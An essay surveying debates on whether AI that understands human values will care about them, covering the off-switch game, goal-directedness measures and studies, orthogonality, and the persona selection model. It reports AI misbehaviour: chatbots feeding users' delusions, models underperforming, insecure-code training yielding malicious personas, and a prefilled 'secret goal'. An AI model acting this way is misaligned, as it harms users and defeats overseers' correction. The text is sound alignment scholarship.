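### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI centred his 2013 reply on this point. He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. The AI understood him, was able to help and didn't hate him, but it didn't care what he had meant.

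A reader of Loosemore's 2015 essay imagined programmers who write a definition of benevolence, B001, and build an AI to maximise it. The reader argued that if the AI later works out that they would have preferred a different definition, B002, it has no more reason to switch than the paperclip-maker had to become kind. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the story he had already refuted.

Bensinger objects that telling an AI to do what we mean doesn't avoid the problem, because the makers have to write its first version, which he calls the seed, before there is any superintelligence to ask for help. They might want to tell it, "Once you understand what 'friendly' means, become friendly." But that instruction also has to be written in code, and the seed doesn't yet know what the word means, so the makers have to supply signs it can use to recognise friendliness. If one of those signs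 is slightly wrong, the finished system may pursue the wrong thing even though it understands their mistake better than they do. If the makers did find code that reliably made an AI care about their real intentions, they would have solved the problem themselves.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks understanding automatically produces obedience. But the timing argument assumes that makers must fix the AI's goals before it can understand them. If a machine could understand ordinary language well before it became dangerous, its makers could use that understanding when setting its goals.

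### Doubt about facts and doubt about the goal

Bensinger's reply doesn't quite address Loosemore's charge of infallibility. An AI that knows it makes mistakes should presumably listen when its programmers tell it that it has made one.

It depends on what the AI is in doubt about. Suppose it chooses the plan $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\,U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid \pi)$ is the probability, according to its world model, that the plan leads to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ is the score its objective gives that outcome. Loosemore's list of possible errors gives the AI reasons to doubt its probabilities or its calculations. It can take all of them seriously without ever doubting $U$. If $U$ measures pleasure, the programmers' protest is no evidence that the drip would fail to produce pleasure.

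In Loosemore's imagined conversation, the programmers first discuss errors in the AI's reasoning, then a "design error" that makes it act against their intentions. The AI can agree that its designers made a mistake and still find nothing wrong with its own reasoning, so Loosemore is wrong to claim that it contradicts itself.

However, nobody has to build an AI that is certain of its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an alternative in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The robot's aim is to do what is good for the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, they will allow the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$,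 where $E$ stands for the expected value. This is never worse than the robot's other choices:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the action in the bad case. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and even the slightest disadvantage to waiting would make it act.

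The game also helps with an argument between Loosemore and Yudkowsky about "checking code", a part of the program that would compare the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought checking was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they always approved. Loosemore asked why the AI would do this without first asking whether they minded. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI must value efficiency above everything, when its designers could easily rank efficiency lower.

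Each of them is right about a different design. An AI whose objective is to hear the word "yes" does as well with a forced "yes" as with a free one, but for an AI whose objective is what the programmers want, their answer matters only as evidence of what they want. In the example above, a forced "yes" would give the robot no information, so it would be acting blindly again and would average 2 instead of 6, even before counting the harm to the person's brain.

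The robot defers only if the person is reliable enough. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 40%. If the robot learns more and becomes 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a person who is wrong less than 5% of the time. The robot therefore has less to gain from asking people as it becomes more confident that it knows what they want.

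Bensinger's problem also applies here, because someone has to make the robot's objective depend on what the person really wants. If it depends on something slightly different, such as what people will approve of, the robot will defer only until it has learned what they approve of. Still, the game shows that an AI can have a goal, pursue it intelligently and accept correction, as long as it is unsure about what the person really wants.

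### What language models changed

In a 2012 dialogue, Hibbard compared learning values with learning language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs based on those rules worked badly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. He thought that nobody could write down human values accurately either, but that machines could learn them.

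Language models have made this look like a good prediction. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, and distinguishes understanding human values from what MIRI called value identification. Solving value identification requires a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. A machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent.

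Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this second problem. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what users intended instead of what they literally said. He expected people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He concluded that one hard part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, so they should be somewhat more optimistic.

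One of Barnett's examples comes from a 2017 talk by Soares about *Fantasia*, the film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the scene was "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

If he is right, Bensinger's timing argument is much weaker, because the makers of a future AI can start with a system that already understands what "friendly" means and try to build its goals from that understanding.

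Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the part that makes predictions. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because so much has to go into the preferences, and it has to go in exactly right. One participant in the discussion summed up Barnett's answer as a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem.

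The telephone comparison isn't quite fair. A stranger on the phone would be slower and less clever than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. But using a model's judgements as an objective has a more serious problem, the same one as in the smiley-face example, even though the model is a much better recogniser. Suppose the model misjudges only one plan in a million, and a powerful system searches a billion plans for the one with the highest score. The model will misjudge about a thousand of them. If any of those are terrible plans with excellent scores, the search may well pick one.

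Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought that current models do care about our preferences, but that the problem had always been getting *powerful* AIs to care *robustly*. He wanted to know whether current models' good behaviour would survive much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could stop users from tricking models past their guardrails without adding separate filters.

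Someone else asked the MIRI side how they could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any of its own. The model's answers about ethics can't settle this, because a system that cared about ethics and one that only predicted human preferences could give the same answers.

Yudkowsky also argued that ordinary morality is the wrong thing to give a superintelligence. He would want it to have values such as "corrigibility", roughly a willingness to accept correction, and thought these were missing from the training data because humans don't have them. But as another participant pointed out, people write about corrigibility, so a language model can learn the concept. This doesn't settle whether training can turn the concept into a goal.

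### Who predicted what

Much of the argument over Barnett's essay was about whether MIRI's researchers had ever predicted that AIs would misunderstand us. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett answered that he hadn't accused anyone of thinking so, and he does say this in the essay's first lines.

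The older texts support Yudkowsky about superintelligence. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could distinguish molecular smiley faces from human smiles. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, says that building systems smart enough to work out the intended goals isn't sufficient. It compares such systems to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but keep using contraception.

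But the texts also support Barnett's narrower claim that MIRI expected that giving a machine a usable account of human values would be hard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was "one of communication", because no set of examples could fully convey a category such as "good". Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is the text that people argue about most. Its narrator wants to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. He uses an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever he specifies more likely, and asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains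 an entire human morality.

Many readers took the Outcome Pump story as a prediction that AIs would lack common sense. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the story isn't about an AI and that its point is how much a superintelligence would have to *want*. His reading is fair, since the Outcome Pump has no mind and can't understand anything. But the other reading is understandable, because a user who asks a language model how to rescue someone from a fire doesn't have to explain that the person should survive.

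One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early, before it could match humans at science in general. This seems to be their most important mistake. They expected a superintelligence to understand people, but didn't expect such useful understanding from much weaker systems. Barnett was therefore right to ask for an update, although we still don't know whether a more powerful system would act on what it understood.

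### Chatbots that encourage delusions

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is already evidence of AIs understanding things without caring about them. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly. Yet it has talked some of them out of taking their medication and encouraged their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a human sociopath, who can listen to any number of ethics lectures without being moved.

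The example is good evidence against the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour. A system can correctly answer general questions about psychosis and still do the wrong thing with a person who has it. But several other explanations also fit this behaviour and have different implications.

The model may not have recognised the illness. Someone in a delusional state doesn't usually say that he is ill. He may describe a discovery in physics or a plot by his neighbours over hundreds of messages, and the model may never connect the conversation with its knowledge of psychosis. That would be ignorance, even though the network contained the relevant medical knowledge.

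Training may also have taught the model to please the user. If people gave higher ratings to agreeable answers, the model could have learned to agree with them even when agreement was harmful. In the earlier formula $G + wH$, $G$ would be the user's approval, and $w$, the weight on welfare, could be positive but too small to matter when the two conflicted. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, except that such a system would give human welfare too little weight rather than none.

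Or the model may have been continuing the conversation in the style in which it began. A language model first learns to predict text, and after a long exchange about secret messages from the stars, the most natural reply may be another secret message. If so, it would be misleading to say that one agent knew the right thing to do and chose otherwise, because the same network would be producing two different characters, one that gives good medical advice and one that feeds the delusion.

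Researchers could test some of these explanations by showing the conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asking what is wrong with the user and what the next reply is likely to do to him. If the copy couldn't tell, that would suggest ignorance. If it answered correctly, the researchers could return to the original conversation and add a plain statement that the user has psychosis and has stopped taking his medication. A model that had merely missed the signs should change its advice. If it kept encouraging him, even though the copy had predicted the harm, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger example.

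## The view that real goals require a humanlike mind

Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree about what an AI would do with its understanding of people, but both assume that a machine can understand things and want things. The philosopher John Searle denied this. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he dismissed the idea that superintelligent computers might kill us of their own accord. His reason, quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), was that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

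### Searle and the Chinese room

Searle relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes back answers that a native speaker would find sensible. He doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

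Philosophers call the way a thought is about something *intentionality*. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that only conscious minds contain information in its own right. He said that books, computers and temperature gauges contain it only in a derivative sense that depends on conscious minds. Applied to goals, this means that a chess program tries to win only in the sense that a gauge "tells" us the temperature.

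Häggström's *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* quotes Searle as saying that if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. Searle also found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer sending out robots to kill every human they recognised. But he thought that a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" would need real malice, and that nothing unconscious could have it.

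This misses Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on malice. The machine that computes digits of pi takes the hospital's electricity without wishing anyone harm. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) criticized Searle for scarcely engaging with Bostrom's ideas, which seems fair. Bostrom wrote in the book that his definition of superintelligence left open whether it would be conscious. He thought a machine could have true intentionality, but that this was irrelevant to his concerns.

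The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that Searle's Chinese room argument is correct. Searle had admitted that a computer program could in principle duplicate all of a human brain's outward behavior. Such a program would need something that functioned as desires do. Häggström calls these "z-desires", after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but experience nothing. If a person can come to want to wipe out humanity, the program can form the z-desire to do so and act on it.

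His more ordinary example is a chess program that plays fast games against itself and adjusts how it values positions. It might come to place a high value on having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns stand in a certain pattern, although no programmer told it to. It will then tend to move its rooks there, and knowing that this is only a z-desire doesn't help its opponent. The example also doesn't fit neatly into Searle's distinction between robots that a person has programmed to kill and machines that set out to kill on their own, because a person gave the program the aim of winning but nobody chose what it would do with its rooks.

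This reply relies on Searle's admission that a machine could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If he is right, a machine's lack of consciousness can't make its behaviour safe. Someone who thought that consciousness does something no program could replicate would have a better argument for safety, but would have to name a dangerous task that requires consciousness.

Luciano Floridi, the other philosopher in the exchange of letters, agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know anything. He described them as no cleverer than a toaster. But he thought the pressing question was what they can achieve now that people have rebuilt so much of the world to suit them.

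If Searle's argument is sound, it would make no sense to resent the machine or call it a murderer, and the responsibility would lie with the people who built and used it. If only conscious beings can have goals, the argument also shows that the machine has none. But it doesn't show that the machine is safe, because someone who accepts the whole argument still has to find out what the machine will do.

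### Chatbots that don't care

Yann LeCun, then Meta's top AI scientist, and his colleague Jacob Browning made a related claim about chatbots when GPT-4 was new. In *The AI We Empower Will Demand More From Us*, Gardels quotes the essay they wrote for Noema, the magazine he edits: "The problem is that they don't care." LeCun and Browning argued that people use conversation to get things they want, such as help or company, and that conversation requires some interest in the other person. In their view, chatbots have no intrinsic goals to reach by talking, don't feel bad about lying, and gain nothing by being honest.

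Unlike Searle, Browning and LeCun drew conclusions about what the machines could do. They thought chatbots could never converse like humans just by producing statistically likely words, and that there were limits to how useful they could be without some grasp of honesty and decency. They also saw "real dangers to relying on them".

"They don't care" can mean that chatbots have no concern for the people they talk to, or that they have no aims at all. The first is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Only the second would be reassuring, because a system that wanted nothing would have no reason to fight for its power supply. But Browning and LeCun claimed only that chatbots lack *intrinsic* goals, and a chatbot with no goals of its own might still pursue one that somebody gave it. Researchers can test how hard it would pursue that goal.

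### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different view of what it means to have a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that under his approach, called the *intentional stance*, we are justified in attributing goals and other mental states to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program can't work out its next move from its circuits, but can often guess it by asking what a strong player who wanted to win would do.

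Searle would answer that this describes a habit of the observer's, not what the program really wants. He may be right, but that doesn't make the predictions any worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that calling a program conscious doesn't change our prediction of its behaviour. By the same reasoning, saying that it isn't conscious shouldn't change the prediction either.

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, a researcher picks a possible goal and works out how an agent pursuing it would behave. Real agents make mistakes, so the researcher considers agents at every level of competence, and assumes that each is as random as its level of competence allows. "Maximum entropy" refers to this assumption. The score measures how much better the best of these imaginary agents predicts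 the system's behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{k}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $U$ is the possible goal, and $k$ is the number of actions available. $\pi_\beta(d\mid s)$ is the probability that an imaginary agent with competence $\beta$ would take action $d$ in situation $s$. The agent acts at random when $\beta=0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is very high.

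Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from an imaginary agent that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

The score is easier to interpret as an amount of evidence. If the first mouse goes towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that result is about seven times as likely from a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time as from one that moves at random. Ten out of ten is 1,024 times as likely from a mouse that always goes towards the cheese as from one that moves at random.

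MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. The agent still played perfectly, but its score for reaching the target fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

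Nothing in the formula refers to experience. A clockwork mouse that made the same moves as a live mouse in the same situations would get the same score, so Searle could accept every score and still say the clockwork mouse wants nothing.

The measure has other limits. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to ask whether a chatbot's goal is to write exactly what it writes. A system that pursues an outcome very effectively can also score low if the researcher forgets to consider that outcome.

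The measure can't always separate final goals from instrumental ones either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. An agent trying to bring something about next week will therefore also appear to have a goal for tomorrow. Dreamer's wooden pickaxes posed the same difficulty.

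*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* raises a similar objection. Researchers do have to choose which goals to test for, but two researchers who choose the same goal and the same environment should get the same score.

### Do language models try?

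A system can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

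They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by around a tenth of the block's height. A careful builder would therefore measure each block several times.

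To find out how well a model could have done, the researchers separately asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Random two-block towers average 15 centimetres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated builder's towers average 17 and the model's average 16. The model has improved on random towers by 1 centimetre out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.5.

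In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some tasks only required naming the best arrangement, while others required building it. During building, one action in five went wrong at random, and the researchers sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version included all of this and also required models to measure the blocks.

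Most of the models performed below their ability. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the test measures something real about them. The ranking was also similar in a test where the tower fell down and the model could either give up or rebuild it. Ability didn't explain the ranking. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to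 "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't do as well as it could have.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a low score may reflect competing goals rather than a lack of goals. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. Otherwise, the result would seem to support Browning and LeCun, since a model that knows it should measure again and doesn't appears not to care. The test also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, because otherwise the small tasks wouldn't reveal its full ability.

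The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but had to leave them out because these models kept inventing the environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how persistent current models are.

Later work examined a reasoning model's internals as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. The model chose worse moves on larger maps and maps with more walls. But rotating the map, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on quirks of the layout.

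When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Someone who saw only those moves might have concluded that its goal was to get keys.

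Arghal and colleagues also used probes, like those in the Sokoban study, to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps in judging whether the model was trying to reach the goal, because a model that heads the wrong way may still be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about where the goal is.

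A model that pursues the goals people give it may still have no goals of its own. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between measured preferences and behaviour across a range of recent language models. This is better evidence for Browning and LeCun's view than the block-stacking results. But the researchers didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost, and they accept that models might seek what they prefer in settings the study didn't cover.

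If Browning and LeCun are right, AI systems have no intrinsic goals. That would remove one source of danger, a system that starts a project nobody gave it. But the pi-computing machine would be as dangerous as before, because somebody asked it for digits of pi.

### Hume and Kant

Some philosophers who accept that machines can have goals think a generally intelligent machine would also be able to question its goals. People sometimes ask whether what they want is worth wanting, and on this view a mind that couldn't do this would lack part of human intelligence. A machine that could do it much better than we can might soon abandon a goal such as making paperclips.

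Whether it would do so depends partly on an old dispute about reason. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", so we can't use it to work out what to want in the first place. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* describes Humeans as holding that learning more about the world shouldn't change a person's desires. This is too simple, as a reader objected beneath the essay. Someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin will stop wanting to when he learns that it is petrol, but he will still want gin. Similarly, a paperclip-maker might lose interest in a particular factory without losing interest in paperclips.

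Immanuel Kant thought that reason places requirements on every rational being, whatever it wants. The best known is to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. A paperclip-maker that treats others as raw material could hardly will everyone to do the same, because someone else might then use it as raw material. The essay says that Kantians expect the desires of rational beings to converge eventually. But the same reader pointed out that Kant gave people most credit for doing right when they wanted to do wrong. For safety, it would be enough if reason changed what a superintelligence did, even if its desires stayed the same.

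The essay gives two reasons why Kant's argument might not protect us. First, the argument applies only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine might be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being such an agent. Second, superintelligences trying to understand the universe might converge on a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant.

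This would be a particular problem for people trying to build friendly machines. The essay argues that a machine can reliably look after us only if it understands from its own experience what it is like to have goals that others can thwart. Such a machine would be a rational agent, so Kant's argument would apply to it. It might start out friendly and then reluctantly set us aside in favor of some higher purpose.

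### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say they think the case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity. As they state it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

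They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would need *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow.

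Müller and Cannon then ask what happens if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. They argue that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would get out of control. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is far better than any human at chess and Go, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. They ask how such a program would act outside its game.

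AlphaZero, like the Sokoban network, can act only on its board, and being able to reflect on whether chess is worth winning wouldn't change that. A system with a broader world model and more ways to act could do much more damage, even if it never questioned its goal. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Their comparison with people is harder to dismiss, but it may not apply to a machine with a single goal. They observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. The person who counts sand also gets hungry, bored and lonely, which gives him reasons to stop. Hume could explain this change as one desire outweighing others. A machine whose only goal was to count sand would have no conflicting goal. Training real systems may well give them many conflicting goals, and reflection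 could change what those systems do, but the result would depend on which goals they started with.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that there are two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligent paperclip-maker could reason about ethics and might sometimes reflect on its final goal, though he leaves open how often. He doubts that reflection would lead it to change the goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. He makes exceptions for bargains and threats, as in the story he co-wrote.

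Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Believers in AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone has negative utility. They think it is arbitrary to assume the machine would have some of these thoughts and not others.

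Häggström answers that a superintelligence could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but might reject it as false, just as a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer games won", killing everyone has no negative utility in itself.

This is a little hasty, because the machine can also understand the words as people use them, a case Häggström considers next. If "negative utility" means more suffering and less pleasure, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone would have negative utility and, like the cube-maker, not care.

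Häggström's weakest reply is to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the paperclip-maker couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström told him that its goal would then never have been just to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. As he later admits, this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is the point in dispute.

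Häggström therefore accepts that his argument would fail if three philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three claims are controversial among philosophers. The third matters most here, because the disagreement is about whether a mind that knows what is right must be moved by it. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

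Even if Müller and Cannon's argument is sound, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack goals, since a mind that revises its goals still has some. It also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be blameless. They describe a standard account of responsibility on which people are responsible only if they know what they are doing and can respond to reasons, including moral ones. On that account, a superintelligence that could reflect on its goals would be easier to blame than one that couldn't.

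This view would rule out danger only if reflection led an AI to values that leave room for people, and did so in time. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. He suggests letting it have almost all of the accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. Even if the true morality were better for us, a machine might be able to wreck a power grid long before it worked out that doing so was wrong.

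## The view that systems trained on human text hold goals in human terms

Some researchers think language models pick up human values as they learn to write, which puts them in a better position than a machine that has to reason its way to good values and might do a lot of damage first. The text from which a model learns how the world works also records what people wanted, admired and condemned. If a model can't learn the facts without also absorbing these judgements, its goals and plans should be in human terms too. This argument mainly concerns the concepts reading of "in human terms".

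### Why not make paperclips out of people?

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes the boldest version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He asks how a language model would complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is". The model picks likely next words, and most writers condemn murder, so it will almost certainly pick something like "evil" rather than "OK".

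Heylighen then imagines asking a very clever model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Even if the model discovered a technique that could turn living tissue into paperclips, he says, there is zero probability that it would suggest using people. Bostrom's paperclip-maker chooses each step for its contribution to the final count, but a language model chooses each step because it is plausible in context. In Heylighen's view, a plausible step is one that people would find sensible and decent as well as useful.

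He thinks any real intelligence must work in roughly this way because of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. If an answer has 500 words and each comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are

$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

possible answers. No computer could evaluate them all, so something has to pick out the few worth considering. In animals, values do this job. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without calculating the effects of swallowing it. Heylighen thinks language models use the values in human writing as their filter, and that an AI guided only by a paperclip count would have no filter. It would have to consider every termite, hurricane and software bug that might get in its way. If it replaced its wooden parts with metal to stop the termites, it would then have to worry about rust.

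This shows that an agent needs a filter, but not that the filter has to include human ethics. A chess program can't examine every possible game either. Stockfish chooses moves with the help of a neural network that has no information about human welfare. A cube-maker could have an equally good filter for what matters in making cubes. It also wouldn't need to deal with every possible obstacle, just as a burglar can cut an alarm wire without thinking about hurricanes.

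The probability of harmful plans in general is also above zero. Heylighen himself worries that a model trying to help a user who is about to be fired might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects safeguards to prevent this. But human writing includes crime novels and many other stories in which blackmail is a plausible next step.

### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, try to explain which human values a model will display. They say a network that has learned to predict text is like an author. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It learns to do this for many real people, fictional characters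 and machines.

Developers then train the network further by rewarding good answers. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's goals, just as it makes sense to discuss David's, even if it is misleading to say that the network has goals. The Assistant can act too much like a human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the idea, reports that Claude once told staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

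The account explains a strange experimental result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Nothing in the code mentioned either. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would secretly put security holes in someone's program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially gives a 5% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer would write insecure code half the time, and a decent one 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

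$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.01}\approx 72\%$$

Researchers found that training a model on insecure code made it broadly malicious, but not when they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. A decent programmer would also write insecure code in response to such a request, so these examples are little evidence of malice.

In another example, someone asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and the researchers started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal, and think the model drew on familiar stories about AI. Heylighen had allowed, almost as a joke, that a model might get the idea of using people for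 paperclips from commentaries on Bostrom. Those commentaries are part of human writing, so a model can learn from that writing both that murder is wrong and how a murderous AI behaves.

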